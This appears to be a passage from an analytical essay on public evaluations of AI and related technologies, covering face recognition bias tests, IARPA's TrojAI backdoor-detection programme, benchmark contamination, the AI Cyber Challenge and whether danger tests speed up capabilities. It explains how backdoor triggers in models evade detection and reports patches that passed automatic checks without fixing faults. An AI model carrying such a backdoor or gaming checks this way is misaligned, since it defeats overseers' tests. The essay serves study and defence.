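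Greater accuracy did not remove the difference, partly because of how people set thresholds. To compare false matches, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000, according to its *FRTE Demographics*. A more accurate algorithm then misses fewer true matches but makes about as many false ones. The people who are falsely matched most often will see fewer false matches only if the developer evens out the rates or the operator raises the threshold.

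Some developers reduced the differences between groups. The Federation of American Scientists looked at eight companies with leading systems that had each submitted at least four versions. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had reduced the differences by region of birth, sex and age. SenseTime's differences had grown, and the other four companies had mixed results. The chief scientist of one leading company credited NIST's tests with helping it find and reduce differences between racial groups. He also estimated that the difference in practice was only a factor of about 1.5, but his company has an interest in a low estimate.

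NIST gave companies another incentive in July 2022, when it published ways to summarise the differences between groups' error rates in a single number. One measure divides the highest group's rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. If four groups have rates of 1, 1, 1 and 16 in a million, the geometric mean is 2 and the score is 8. Within a few months, Idemia was advertising its results as the fairest among the 100 most accurate algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms in latest NIST*. An international standard now requires this measure and a second one.

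The timing suggests that publishing a fairness score gave companies something to compete on, though without a comparison group it is unclear how much they would have improved anyway. Companies could still ignore the problem, as SenseTime's results show.

NIST's December 2025 update found that the error rates of leading face recognition algorithms still generally differed between demographic groups, although some developers had addressed the problem since 2019. With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women produced false matches about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. The 200-fold difference was partly due to the database, which contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women. Adjusted for that, the difference was roughly 60-fold per comparison.

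Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that newer entries in NIST's separate test of age-estimation software also showed shrinking differences between demographic groups in May 2026.

### Who acts on the results?

NIST's photographs are much better than those in many police investigations. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors by March 2026. Christopher Gatlin, one of those arrested, spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a partly hidden face. Police had steered the crime victim towards identifying him, which they later admitted was improper, and a test of the software alone could not have measured that risk.

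The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters, mostly in non-white neighbourhoods. False matches led staff to confront customers and search an 11-year-old girl. The Federal Trade Commission found that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before or after installing it, and banned the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years. Published test results do little for the public if the buyer neither reads them nor runs its own tests.

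A British case shows that even a buyer who commissions a test may not act on it. The Home Office, the interior ministry, asked the National Physical Laboratory to test the algorithm that police use to search about 19 million custody photographs. The test measured false matches by group, as NIST had done, though it wasn't a contest. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* gives the false match rates at one of the lower thresholds as 0.04 percent for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9 percent.

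Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The chiefs ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the next month after forces complained about losing leads. The share of searches that produced possible matches had fallen from 56 to 14 percent. This was weak evidence of how much useful information the police had given up, because the figures don't measure how many of the lost matches were correct.

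The public found out more than a year later. In its *Summary* (2025), the Home Office said that the bias occurred "in a limited set of circumstances" and that trained staff check every possible match. It had also bought a new algorithm that could run without significant differences between groups, so the private test had some use. But in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, complained that nobody had told it about the bias, despite its regular meetings with the Home Office and police.

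By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people officers had questioned because of a false match. The test identified the problem, but the first people to see the results would lose leads if they fixed it.

### Scoring harmful search results

Face recognition errors are easy to define, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. In search, TREC's usual scores could fail to reflect the harm at all. A search engine could get a perfect score for relevance even if it answered a question about curing cancer with ten pages recommending a useless remedy.

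TREC's health misinformation track therefore had assessors consider whether a page's advice was correct as well as whether the page was on topic. The organisers could then raise a system's score for ranking helpful pages highly and lower it for harmful ones. The fair ranking track's score estimated how much reader attention each position in a list would attract, and compared how that attention was spread across groups, such as articles about different parts of the world.

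TREC's legal track produced the clearest warning for users. In 2007, its organisers estimated that the kind of keyword searches opposing lawyers negotiate had found only about 22 percent of the relevant documents. Lawyers who relied on such searches could miss most of the evidence without realising it. Judges had the power to act on this result, as Judge Grimm's ruling about the track showed.

### Looking for hidden backdoors

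TrojAI came closest to a common-task evaluation of AI security. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched the programme in 2019, and NIST ran most of the testing. The programme aimed to detect trojans, or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker builds into a model. The model works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in a picture or a particular phrase. An ordinary accuracy test won't find the trojan unless the test data happens to include the trigger.

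*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how the organisers trained 19,264 models and put trojans in about half of them. Teams used some of these models to develop detectors, which estimated the probability that a given model contained a trojan.

In this sequestered test, teams submitted their detectors, and NIST ran them on withheld models using computers with no network connection. If NIST had sent out the test models, researchers could have inspected them by hand, and the contest would no longer have measured automatic detection.

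| Type of model | Datasets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, such as answering questions | 6 | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error | 4 | 1,912 |
| Finding objects in pictures | 2 | 918 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 |

NIST used two main scores for detection. Cross-entropy, where lower is better, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the detector gave to the right answer. A detector that always answers 50 percent scores 0.69. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply, and a detector that gives the right answer only a 1 percent chance scores 4.6 on that model. The organisers found that detectors that could tell trojaned models from clean ones still scored badly if their probabilities were poorly calibrated. They therefore also used ROC-AUC, the chance that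 a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Two methods emerged from the rounds. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers. It is quick, but it worked best on small models and when the detector had similar models to learn from. Trigger inversion reconstructs an input that would set off the trojan. It needs much more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

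The contest also showed a problem with the definition of a trojan. Clean models sometimes learned shortcuts that behaved like trojans, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit these "natural trojans", so a detector that flagged one had found a real weakness, even though the contest scored it as a false alarm.

False alarms would matter more outside the contest, where most models are probably clean. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones. If half the models contain trojans, as in the contest, 90 percent of the detector's warnings are correct. If only one model in 1,000 contains a trojan, fewer than 1 percent of the warnings are correct.

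Detectors also tended to overfit to the conditions of one round. They were very sensitive to changes such as how long a model had trained, and a technique that worked on images often failed on language without much more work. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from one team, but the gains did not always carry over to another set of withheld models.

In later rounds, teams tried to remove trojans without damaging the model's normal performance. They could reduce a trojan's effect but couldn't guarantee that the trojan was gone. Reese and colleagues recommend combining model inspection, checks on where data and models came from, and monitoring after release, since no single safeguard is enough.

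They are most pessimistic about large language models, which made up only 1 percent of the models in the contest and had at most 9 billion parameters. There are too many possible text inputs to search for a trigger, and an attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase. They conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for today's largest models.

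## Do public tests of today's AI models speed up capabilities?

When DARPA restarted speech research in the 1980s, laboratories needed its recordings, scoring rules and money. The companies behind today's leading AI models have more data and computers than any agency could give them, and they test their models privately. A public test probably helps them less than DARPA's naval sentences helped BBN and Carnegie Mellon. However, developers can now train a model on an automatically graded test, so some public tests affect capabilities more directly.

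### Which of the old channels still work?

Shared data has lost most of its importance for the leading companies, which collect or buy their own. It still helps universities and small firms.

Very few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but anyone can rent one and build a system around it. One of the smallest finalist teams in the AI Cyber Challenge, a DARPA contest that ended in 2025, had AI write over 90 percent of its code and finished fourth of seven, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study written mostly by contestants and organisers.

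The old requirement to explain the winning method has largely disappeared for the leading AI companies. They announce scores with each new model but keep most of their training methods secret. Rivals learn that a score is possible, which is somewhat useful, but they learn little about how to reach it.

Developers can use any automatic score to improve a model step by step, and the companies have plenty of private ones. A public test speeds up progress most when it measures a skill that nobody had found a way to score. Investors deciding what to fund now get better evidence from paying customers than from benchmarks, though companies still advertise their scores.

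Public tests can still settle arguments among academics and direct their attention. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States for *More than Marketing?*, all of whom had used benchmarks at work or decided against it. In research, the existence of a benchmark could make a subfield grow. People in product development and policy often found the scores inadequate for real decisions. They might reject a model because of a low score, but a high score was not enough to persuade them to use it. The sample is small, but the result counts against defending public tests as a source of information, because researchers got more out of the scores than the people who had to decide what to do about a model.

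### Tests as training environments

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This requires a supply of tasks and a program to score attempts, and many modern benchmarks contain both.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published one version of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt earns a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program then compares each attempt with the others:

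advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

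A test that is far too hard makes a poor training environment. If a model has a 1 percent chance of passing on each attempt, eight attempts will all fail 92 percent of the time. The most useful tests for training are those that models sometimes pass.

DeepSeek trained a model this way on problems with checkable answers, without giving it worked solutions. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

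Developers can copy a public test's format to make training tasks, without training on the test itself. SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, gives models real faults to fix in open-source software and checks the fixes with each project's own tests. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, collected 2,438 similar tasks from other projects. Training models on successful attempts at these tasks raised the share of SWE-bench tasks they solved by up to 19 percentage points. This is good evidence that a test's design can help people build better models. It doesn't show that the leading companies needed the help, since any of them could have thought of using software's existing tests for training.

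Some people want AI capabilities to advance faster. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, helped launch Mechanize, a company whose stated aim is to enable the full automation of the economy. It makes simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data, and for such a company a benchmark is nearly the same product as a training environment.

### How fast do new tests fall?

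When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its game-like puzzles, but leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

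Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, stayed difficult a little longer. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8 percent in the benchmark's paper in early 2025. Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, although that model could use tools.

These figures show how fast the models improved, but not why. Larger training runs and better methods would have raised the scores even if no developer had targeted either test. The setup also affects scores, and changing it moved one model's ARC-AGI-3 score by 30 points.

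A fairer check for an effect would compare models' progress on well-known public tests with their progress on unpublished tests of similar skills. If models improved faster on the public tests, either those tests were influencing the direction of research or developers were fitting their models to the test items. Testing the models on new items of the same kind could distinguish between these explanations.

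### A danger gauge that became a sales figure

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up set of 500 SWE-bench problems released in August 2024, partly to measure danger. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes software engineering as a key component of the "Medium" risk level for autonomous models in the company's safety framework. Developers soon made the score a standard part of their announcements of new models.

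By February 2026 OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is faulty problems in the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, so the company examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, one problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the instructions never mentioned that name.

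That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If no model could solve them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84 percent, and the leading model had already scored within three points of that.

The other reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized problems. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, and Google's model could do so from a problem's identification number alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which would be worth 6 points on the full benchmark. In one case, its written reasoning showed that it had memorized the release notes for the software it was repairing.

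OpenAI sells models that the benchmark ranks, so it isn't a neutral judge, but its findings count against its own models too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of independent results, also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The old photograph benchmarks held up better under reuse. Recht found that models kept the same ranking when tested on new pictures. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* lists independence between model and test data among the conditions for using a score to estimate performance on new cases. Training a model on public software can break that condition even if nobody intends to cheat. This has mixed implications for the debate about acceleration, because a memorised answer raises the score without making the model more capable but also ruins the score as a measure of danger.

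### Who paid for FrontierMath?

Companies now also pay for tests that rank their own models. In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult original mathematics problems. Leading models at the time solved under 2 percent of them. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent, and Epoch disclosed around the same time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

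Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement. Besiroglu, then at Epoch, said that Epoch's contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set for checking.

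No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10 percent, but the model version, computing budget and problem set had all changed since December. The critics had a good case even if nobody trained on the problems, because a company that can see the answers can use them to choose between versions of its model. OpenAI's rivals could not do this, whereas NIST's contestants had all worked from the same material.

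### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, is the closest modern equivalent of the speech tests. Teams built systems that had to find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help.

Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs. They wrote most of these by hand, drawing on old flaws, so that no model could have memorised them.

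A system earned up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw, up to 6 for a patch that fixed it, and up to 7 more for correctly linking its findings about one flaw. Late answers earned as little as half. The organisers also reduced a team's points on each project if many of its submissions were wrong. Zhang and colleagues give reductions of 6 percent at 50 percent accuracy and 13 percent at 40 percent. These fit the formula

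share of points kept = 1 − (1 − r)^4

where r is the share of submissions that were correct. Guessing was cheap until a team did too much of it. Theori, a team of American and South Korean researchers, had more points than the runner-up before this penalty and came third after it.

The seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 percent. The two rounds are hard to compare because the flaws, the budgets and some rules had changed, and the language models had improved.

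Team Atlanta, led by researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung and elsewhere, won $4 million with 393 points to the runner-up's 219. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. The second- and third-placed systems performed worse from partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space.

Whether the contest sped up AI depends partly on how much of the task standard tools can do. Zhang and colleagues later gave Claude Code, an ordinary coding assistant, the inputs that triggered each of the 63 flaws, and it correctly patched 33 for about $120. Fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program altered inputs until it crashes, found 34 without any language model. They conclude that a system that reliably applied such standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

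Nearly all the teams rented commercial models, and only one used an open model that it had trained further. The contest therefore advanced the engineering around the models much more than the models themselves. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 and said it was too dangerous to release publicly, the former contestants were mostly unfazed, according to Channel Dive. They had already been working for some time with AI that found flaws.

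The Claude Code experiment also shows a limit of automatic grading. Another 20 of its patches passed every automatic check, but experts who read them found that they were wrong. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause. A developer who used those checks as a training environment would have rewarded the model for these patches too.

DARPA revived the old practice of publishing the winner's method. Teams had to release their systems to collect any of the $29.5 million in prizes (DARPA, 2024). Defenders got free tools, which attackers can also download.

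Finding vulnerabilities helps both defenders and attackers. A maintainer needs an input that triggers a flaw to prove the flaw exists, and an attacker can use the same input as a starting point. Trail of Bits (2024), the security firm that came second, had earlier built a method for the British government to rate how well language models could help with attacks. Its tasks included finding vulnerabilities, which was also central to the contest.

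DARPA's rules favoured defence by giving up to three times as much credit for a patch as for an input that triggered a flaw. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016 required systems to exploit flaws as well as repair them.

The 2025 finalists also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, reports that the software's maintainers didn't consider some of them security problems. Still, repairing a real flaw helps defenders without giving attackers anything, unlike a higher benchmark score.

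### Safety scores that measure capability

Some critics complain instead that work on general capabilities can pass for work on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how closely safety benchmarks followed general ability. They collected 26 chat models' scores on a dozen tests of capabilities such as mathematics and general knowledge, and applied principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that best separated the models. They used this combination, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, as each model's capabilities score.

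They calculated each safety benchmark's rank correlation with that score. A correlation of 1 means the more capable model always looks safer, and −1 means it always looks less safe.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
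| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −0.86 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

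About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. A company could improve its scores on them by training a bigger model and then describe the result as progress on safety. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of only 0.68 with one another.

The correlations show that safety scores would often have risen without safety research, but not that this research made any model more capable. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and some of these relationships may have changed since.

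Choosing a different score can solve part of the problem. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a general-knowledge test. One of the two quantities it adds together shrinks as a model gets more answers right. When Ren and colleagues measured only the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, the correlation fell to 0.20.

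They consider the weapons benchmarks unlikely to mislead in this way, because a more capable model gets a worse safety score. That is reasonable, but a correlation of −0.88 also means that the biosecurity test ranked models in roughly the reverse order of a general test. It could serve as a public warning that dangerous knowledge was growing, but it added little to what people could already guess from a model's general ability.

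### Is the warning worth the speed?

In 2023, Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, made the best-known case for publishing information about what models can do. He had supported the creation of ARC Evals, the testing group that became METR, so he was defending work he believed in. He argued that sharing this information greatly reduces risk, even if it also attracts investment. He put the benefits at 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration, which he called a wild guess.

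He gave several reasons to expect little acceleration. People who build models already know their strengths and weaknesses, so published results mostly inform outsiders. Developers were already pushing so hard that extra enthusiasm would add less and less. He also thought that recent progress had come mainly from larger scale and better efficiency, neither of which required knowing in detail what models could do. But governments and company leaders might respond only to clear evidence of danger.

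Christiano also argued that some progress now slows progress later, because it uses up easy improvements. Suppose a test speeds up AI agents by one day now, gives back g days later, and a later day is worth v times as much for preparing. The net gain is

g × v − 1

Christiano guessed that g was about 0.5 and v about 2, which gives zero. He thought g could reasonably be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, so the result could range from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. He was therefore unsure whether speeding up agents was good or bad, and based the case for publishing mainly on the value of the information.

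Part of Christiano's argument was that agents would be relatively safe because he expected them to work through steps that people could follow. Critics replied that companies would train agents by reinforcement learning in complicated environments. Such training has grown since then, which supports the critics and also weakens the claim that detailed tests do little for developers.

Other people who worried about AI mostly shared his conclusion. Before funding new benchmarks in 2023, a grant-maker surveyed 47 senior people who worked full time on reducing extreme risks from AI. Thirty answered, and 25 of them were positive about the plan, though people who opposed it may have been less likely to reply.

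The benefits depend on somebody acting on the warning. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, argues that nobody does. Its author knew of no model that outside testers had blocked or delayed by early 2026. The essay says little about acceleration. It complains that evaluators make the public prove that a model is dangerous, when companies should have to prove that it is safe. Evaluators also rely on the companies for access, so they have a reason to keep quiet.

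People who replied to the essay pointed to laws in the European Union, California and New York, and said that evaluators had helped get such laws passed. It is also easier for legislators to require companies to test their models if competent testers already exist. These are good answers to the claim that evaluations are useless, but they don't show that evaluation results have yet changed what a company released.

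The warnings that tests provide may also be unreliable. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that safety arguments often assume that a model which fails a test lacks the ability, and that testers will see early signs of a dangerous ability before it arrives. Pesce (2026), in *Why Evals are Hard*, argues that regulators' new limits depend on measurements that nobody fully trusts. If so, society may be accepting the acceleration without getting a reliable warning.

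In his estimate, Christiano treated test results, the tasks themselves and small improvements in agent design as one kind of information. There was less reason to separate them in 2023. A developer can now train on published tasks that come with an automatic grader, but can do much less with a published score alone.

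## Can a public test inform about danger without speeding up capabilities?

An evaluator can publish a model's score but keep the questions secret, which shows the public what the model can do without giving developers new tasks to train on. In speech, search and translation, DARPA and NIST had little reason to separate measuring systems from helping developers, because they wanted the systems to improve. Anyone designing a test to warn of danger has to reconsider what to score, who holds the data, who sees the results, and what decision a result triggers.

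In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which shows how the agency makes these choices today. NIST (2026) invites "data providers" to bring an original dataset that nobody else can obtain and a task to perform on it. "Model providers" submit models, which NIST runs on the sequestered data. A public leaderboard will list each model by name, with its scores and their uncertainty. The programme's stated purposes are to offer a neutral host, to use data that has never been public, and to measure the state of the art; they do not include detecting danger.

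### What to score

The older programmes scored how well a system did a job the sponsor wanted done, and AITE does the same. In each of its first three tests, a model receives images and responds in text.

| Test | What the skill is for | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Tuning tiny devices that hold single electrons, which experts still do partly by trial and error | 641 | Mean squared error |
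| Human genome variant curation | Building the reference data that laboratories use to check genetic tests | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety event recognition | Spotting emergencies in camera images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

A detection cost function lets the organisers set different penalties for missed emergencies and false alarms, so AITE can partly account for the harm caused by a model's errors. Dangerous-capability evaluations address a different kind of harm, which a model can cause when it succeeds at its task.

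NIST's *AITE Overview* promises harder versions of each task as models improve, which is how DARPA ran its speech tests. NIST's question-and-answer page, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, says the programme will help "facilitate the acceleration of AI innovation". That is a reasonable aim for genomics and emergency response.

Another part of NIST is working on a measure better suited to warning, called uplift, which is the help a model gives people beyond what they could already do. In November 2026 NIST's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), asked for comments on draft guidance, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's official term for all AI. The centre's previous draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices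 for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, dealt with tests that a computer can run and grade by itself.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes how an uplift test for biological weapons could work. Testers ask novices to carry out a simulation of the main steps, some with access to a model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds:

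uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Suppose 12 of 100 volunteers succeed with the model, and 4 of another 100 succeed without it. The uplift is 8 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.04 × 0.96/100), or 3.8 points, so 200 volunteers are barely enough to show that the model helped at all.

Translation researchers moved from human raters to BLEU because of the same sort of expense. When a test is meant as a warning, that expense is an advantage. Nobody can run a 200-person trial every hour to tune a model, or use one as the reward in millions of training attempts, so an uplift trial is much harder to use for building better models than an automatic benchmark.

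Uplift alone doesn't measure danger, though. Employers also want to know how much a model helps their staff, and NIST mentions "workforce or productivity uplift" in describing a project on evaluation methods. Depending on the task, the same trial design could reveal a weapons risk or help a company sell laboratory software.

DualChem, released in October 2026, is a cheaper compromise. Scale AI built it with CAISSI, which chose the subject of chemistry. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the test has 600 questions about chemistry that people could use for good or ill. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67 percent. The researchers also compared the models' judgements of risk with those of experts. Even when a model identified that a question might be dangerous,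 it usually answered, and it was no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

The finding about refusals is the more useful warning. A company could quote 67 percent accuracy in a sales brochure, as companies did with SWE-bench Verified, but it would gain nothing from advertising that its model can't tell when to refuse.

### Who holds the data

DARPA sent contestants the test recordings, and TREC still sends out its documents and topics. Researchers reused the old material for years, which helped the field progress. Reuse is mostly a problem for a danger test, because developers can train on the released questions, which ruins the measurement, and people may learn something harmful from some of them.

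AITE's approach would work well here, as it did in NIST's face recognition tests and in TrojAI. NIST says it will protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a legal category for sensitive material that isn't classified. According to the road map, NIST also expects to accept operational government data in that category. So NIST could probably run some danger tests on the same computers and change little except the task, though a test built on classified weapons knowledge would need a more secure system.

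Sequestering test questions works only if the tester also gets the model, because a company that runs the model on its own servers can see every question the tester sends. But handing the model over puts the company at risk of losing its most valuable property. NIST is working with OpenMined, which makes privacy software, on ways around this problem. ExecutiveGov describes the goal as rigorous testing even when nobody can share the underlying data, models or benchmarks.

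Hidden questions are also hard to check. OpenAI could read the SWE-bench Verified problems, and it found faults in 59 percent of those it examined. If a hidden danger test has similar faults, a capable model may look harmless and no outsider will be able to find out why. Publishing questions once they have been replaced would help, as TREC's reusable collections did for search, but a recipe for a dangerous chemical is still dangerous after a test stops using it. Letting independent experts inspect the questions is a better solution for those topics.

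### Who sees the results

TREC publishes every run under the name of the organisation that submitted it. The government is less open about its tests for danger. NIST (2026), in slides from March, lists agreements with three leading AI companies to share results confidentially so that the companies can improve their safeguards. A government taskforce passes findings to national security agencies. The public is more likely to see results for Chinese models, since the administration told NIST in its AI Action Plan to publish evaluations of those as appropriate.

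In November 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release key documents about the administration's voluntary AI testing framework, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. The office sent its refusal by letter to Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September.

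There are good reasons to hide test questions about weapons, and an attacker could use some results to choose a model. Those reasons don't obviously apply to the rules of the testing scheme. When outsiders cannot see how a test works, they can't tell whether a reassuring result means the model was safe or the test was easy. They also can't tell whether officials ignored a bad result, as British police chiefs did after the Home Office's private test of face recognition.

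Congress may make this secrecy permanent. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, from Senators Young and Cantwell, would create a voluntary testing programme for large models. Anything a company deemed confidential would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and officials could publish only aggregated results without names. The public might learn that two models out of nine had failed a test, but not which two. The likely argument for anonymity is that companies won't volunteer if they expect bad publicity. That may be true, but customers and state regulators can do very little with a test failure if they don't know which model failed.

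Private testers face the same problem. The testing group METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers. The company also has a commercial interest in secrecy, so readers can't easily judge how much weight its acceleration argument deserves.

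METR had at least negotiated the right to reveal that Anthropic had made cuts and to say whether METR's findings depended on the missing evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A government tester could adopt the same rule with almost no extra work. This would help readers judge how far to trust the conclusion while revealing very little to rivals about how to train a model.

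### What decision the result triggers

DARPA used scores to defend its budget, and under GALE a translation team that missed its accuracy target could lose its funding. TREC's scores triggered no official decision, and AITE is closer to TREC. NIST does not endorse any product on the leaderboard and warns that, with so few tasks, people should not expect a model to perform similarly on new ones.

A warning needs to be tied to a decision, preferably one made before the test is scored. Some companies have published safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities in advance and tie test results to their own decisions about developing or releasing a model. For DualChem, Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government has to interpret the results and decide what to do. But the Senate bill would give NIST no new enforcement power, however bad a result was.

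A company that wants to show a model is safe needs an upper limit on what the model can do. If the model fails an easy test of a dangerous skill, it probably can't do the harder real task, but once it passes, the test no longer provides that limit. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that companies are losing the ability to justify releases this way, and suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that the abilities relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure.

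This makes it harder to warn of danger without speeding up capabilities. To keep an upper limit, testers need tasks that are too hard for current models. Such tasks become good training material as soon as models start to pass them occasionally. The warning also matters most then, so that is the worst time for the tasks to be public.

Nobody knows how reliable any of these limits are. NIST lists how well tests before release predict risks afterwards among its open research questions.

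### When is a warning worth the acceleration?

A simple formula shows how these choices interact. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented:

net gain in preparation = p × w − a

Here w is the months of warning a test gives, p is the chance that anyone acts on the warning, and a is the months by which the test brings the danger closer. Suppose a test gives six months of warning and brings the danger one month closer. If there is a 50 percent chance that someone acts, the gain is 0.5 × 6 − 1, or 2 months. If the chance is 10 percent, the loss is 0.4 months. The test breaks even when p equals a/w, which is about 17 percent in this example.

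Secrecy changes both p and a. Suppose testers tell only the developer, and the test hastens the danger by 0.1 months but has only a 10 percent chance of leading to action. The gain is 0.5 months. If they publish the score and the method but hide the questions, a might be 0.2 months and p 40 percent, for a gain of 2.2 months. On these numbers, it is better to publish the results and hide only the questions. Someone who thinks that companies act on private warnings and governments ignore public ones would choose different numbers and get the opposite answer.

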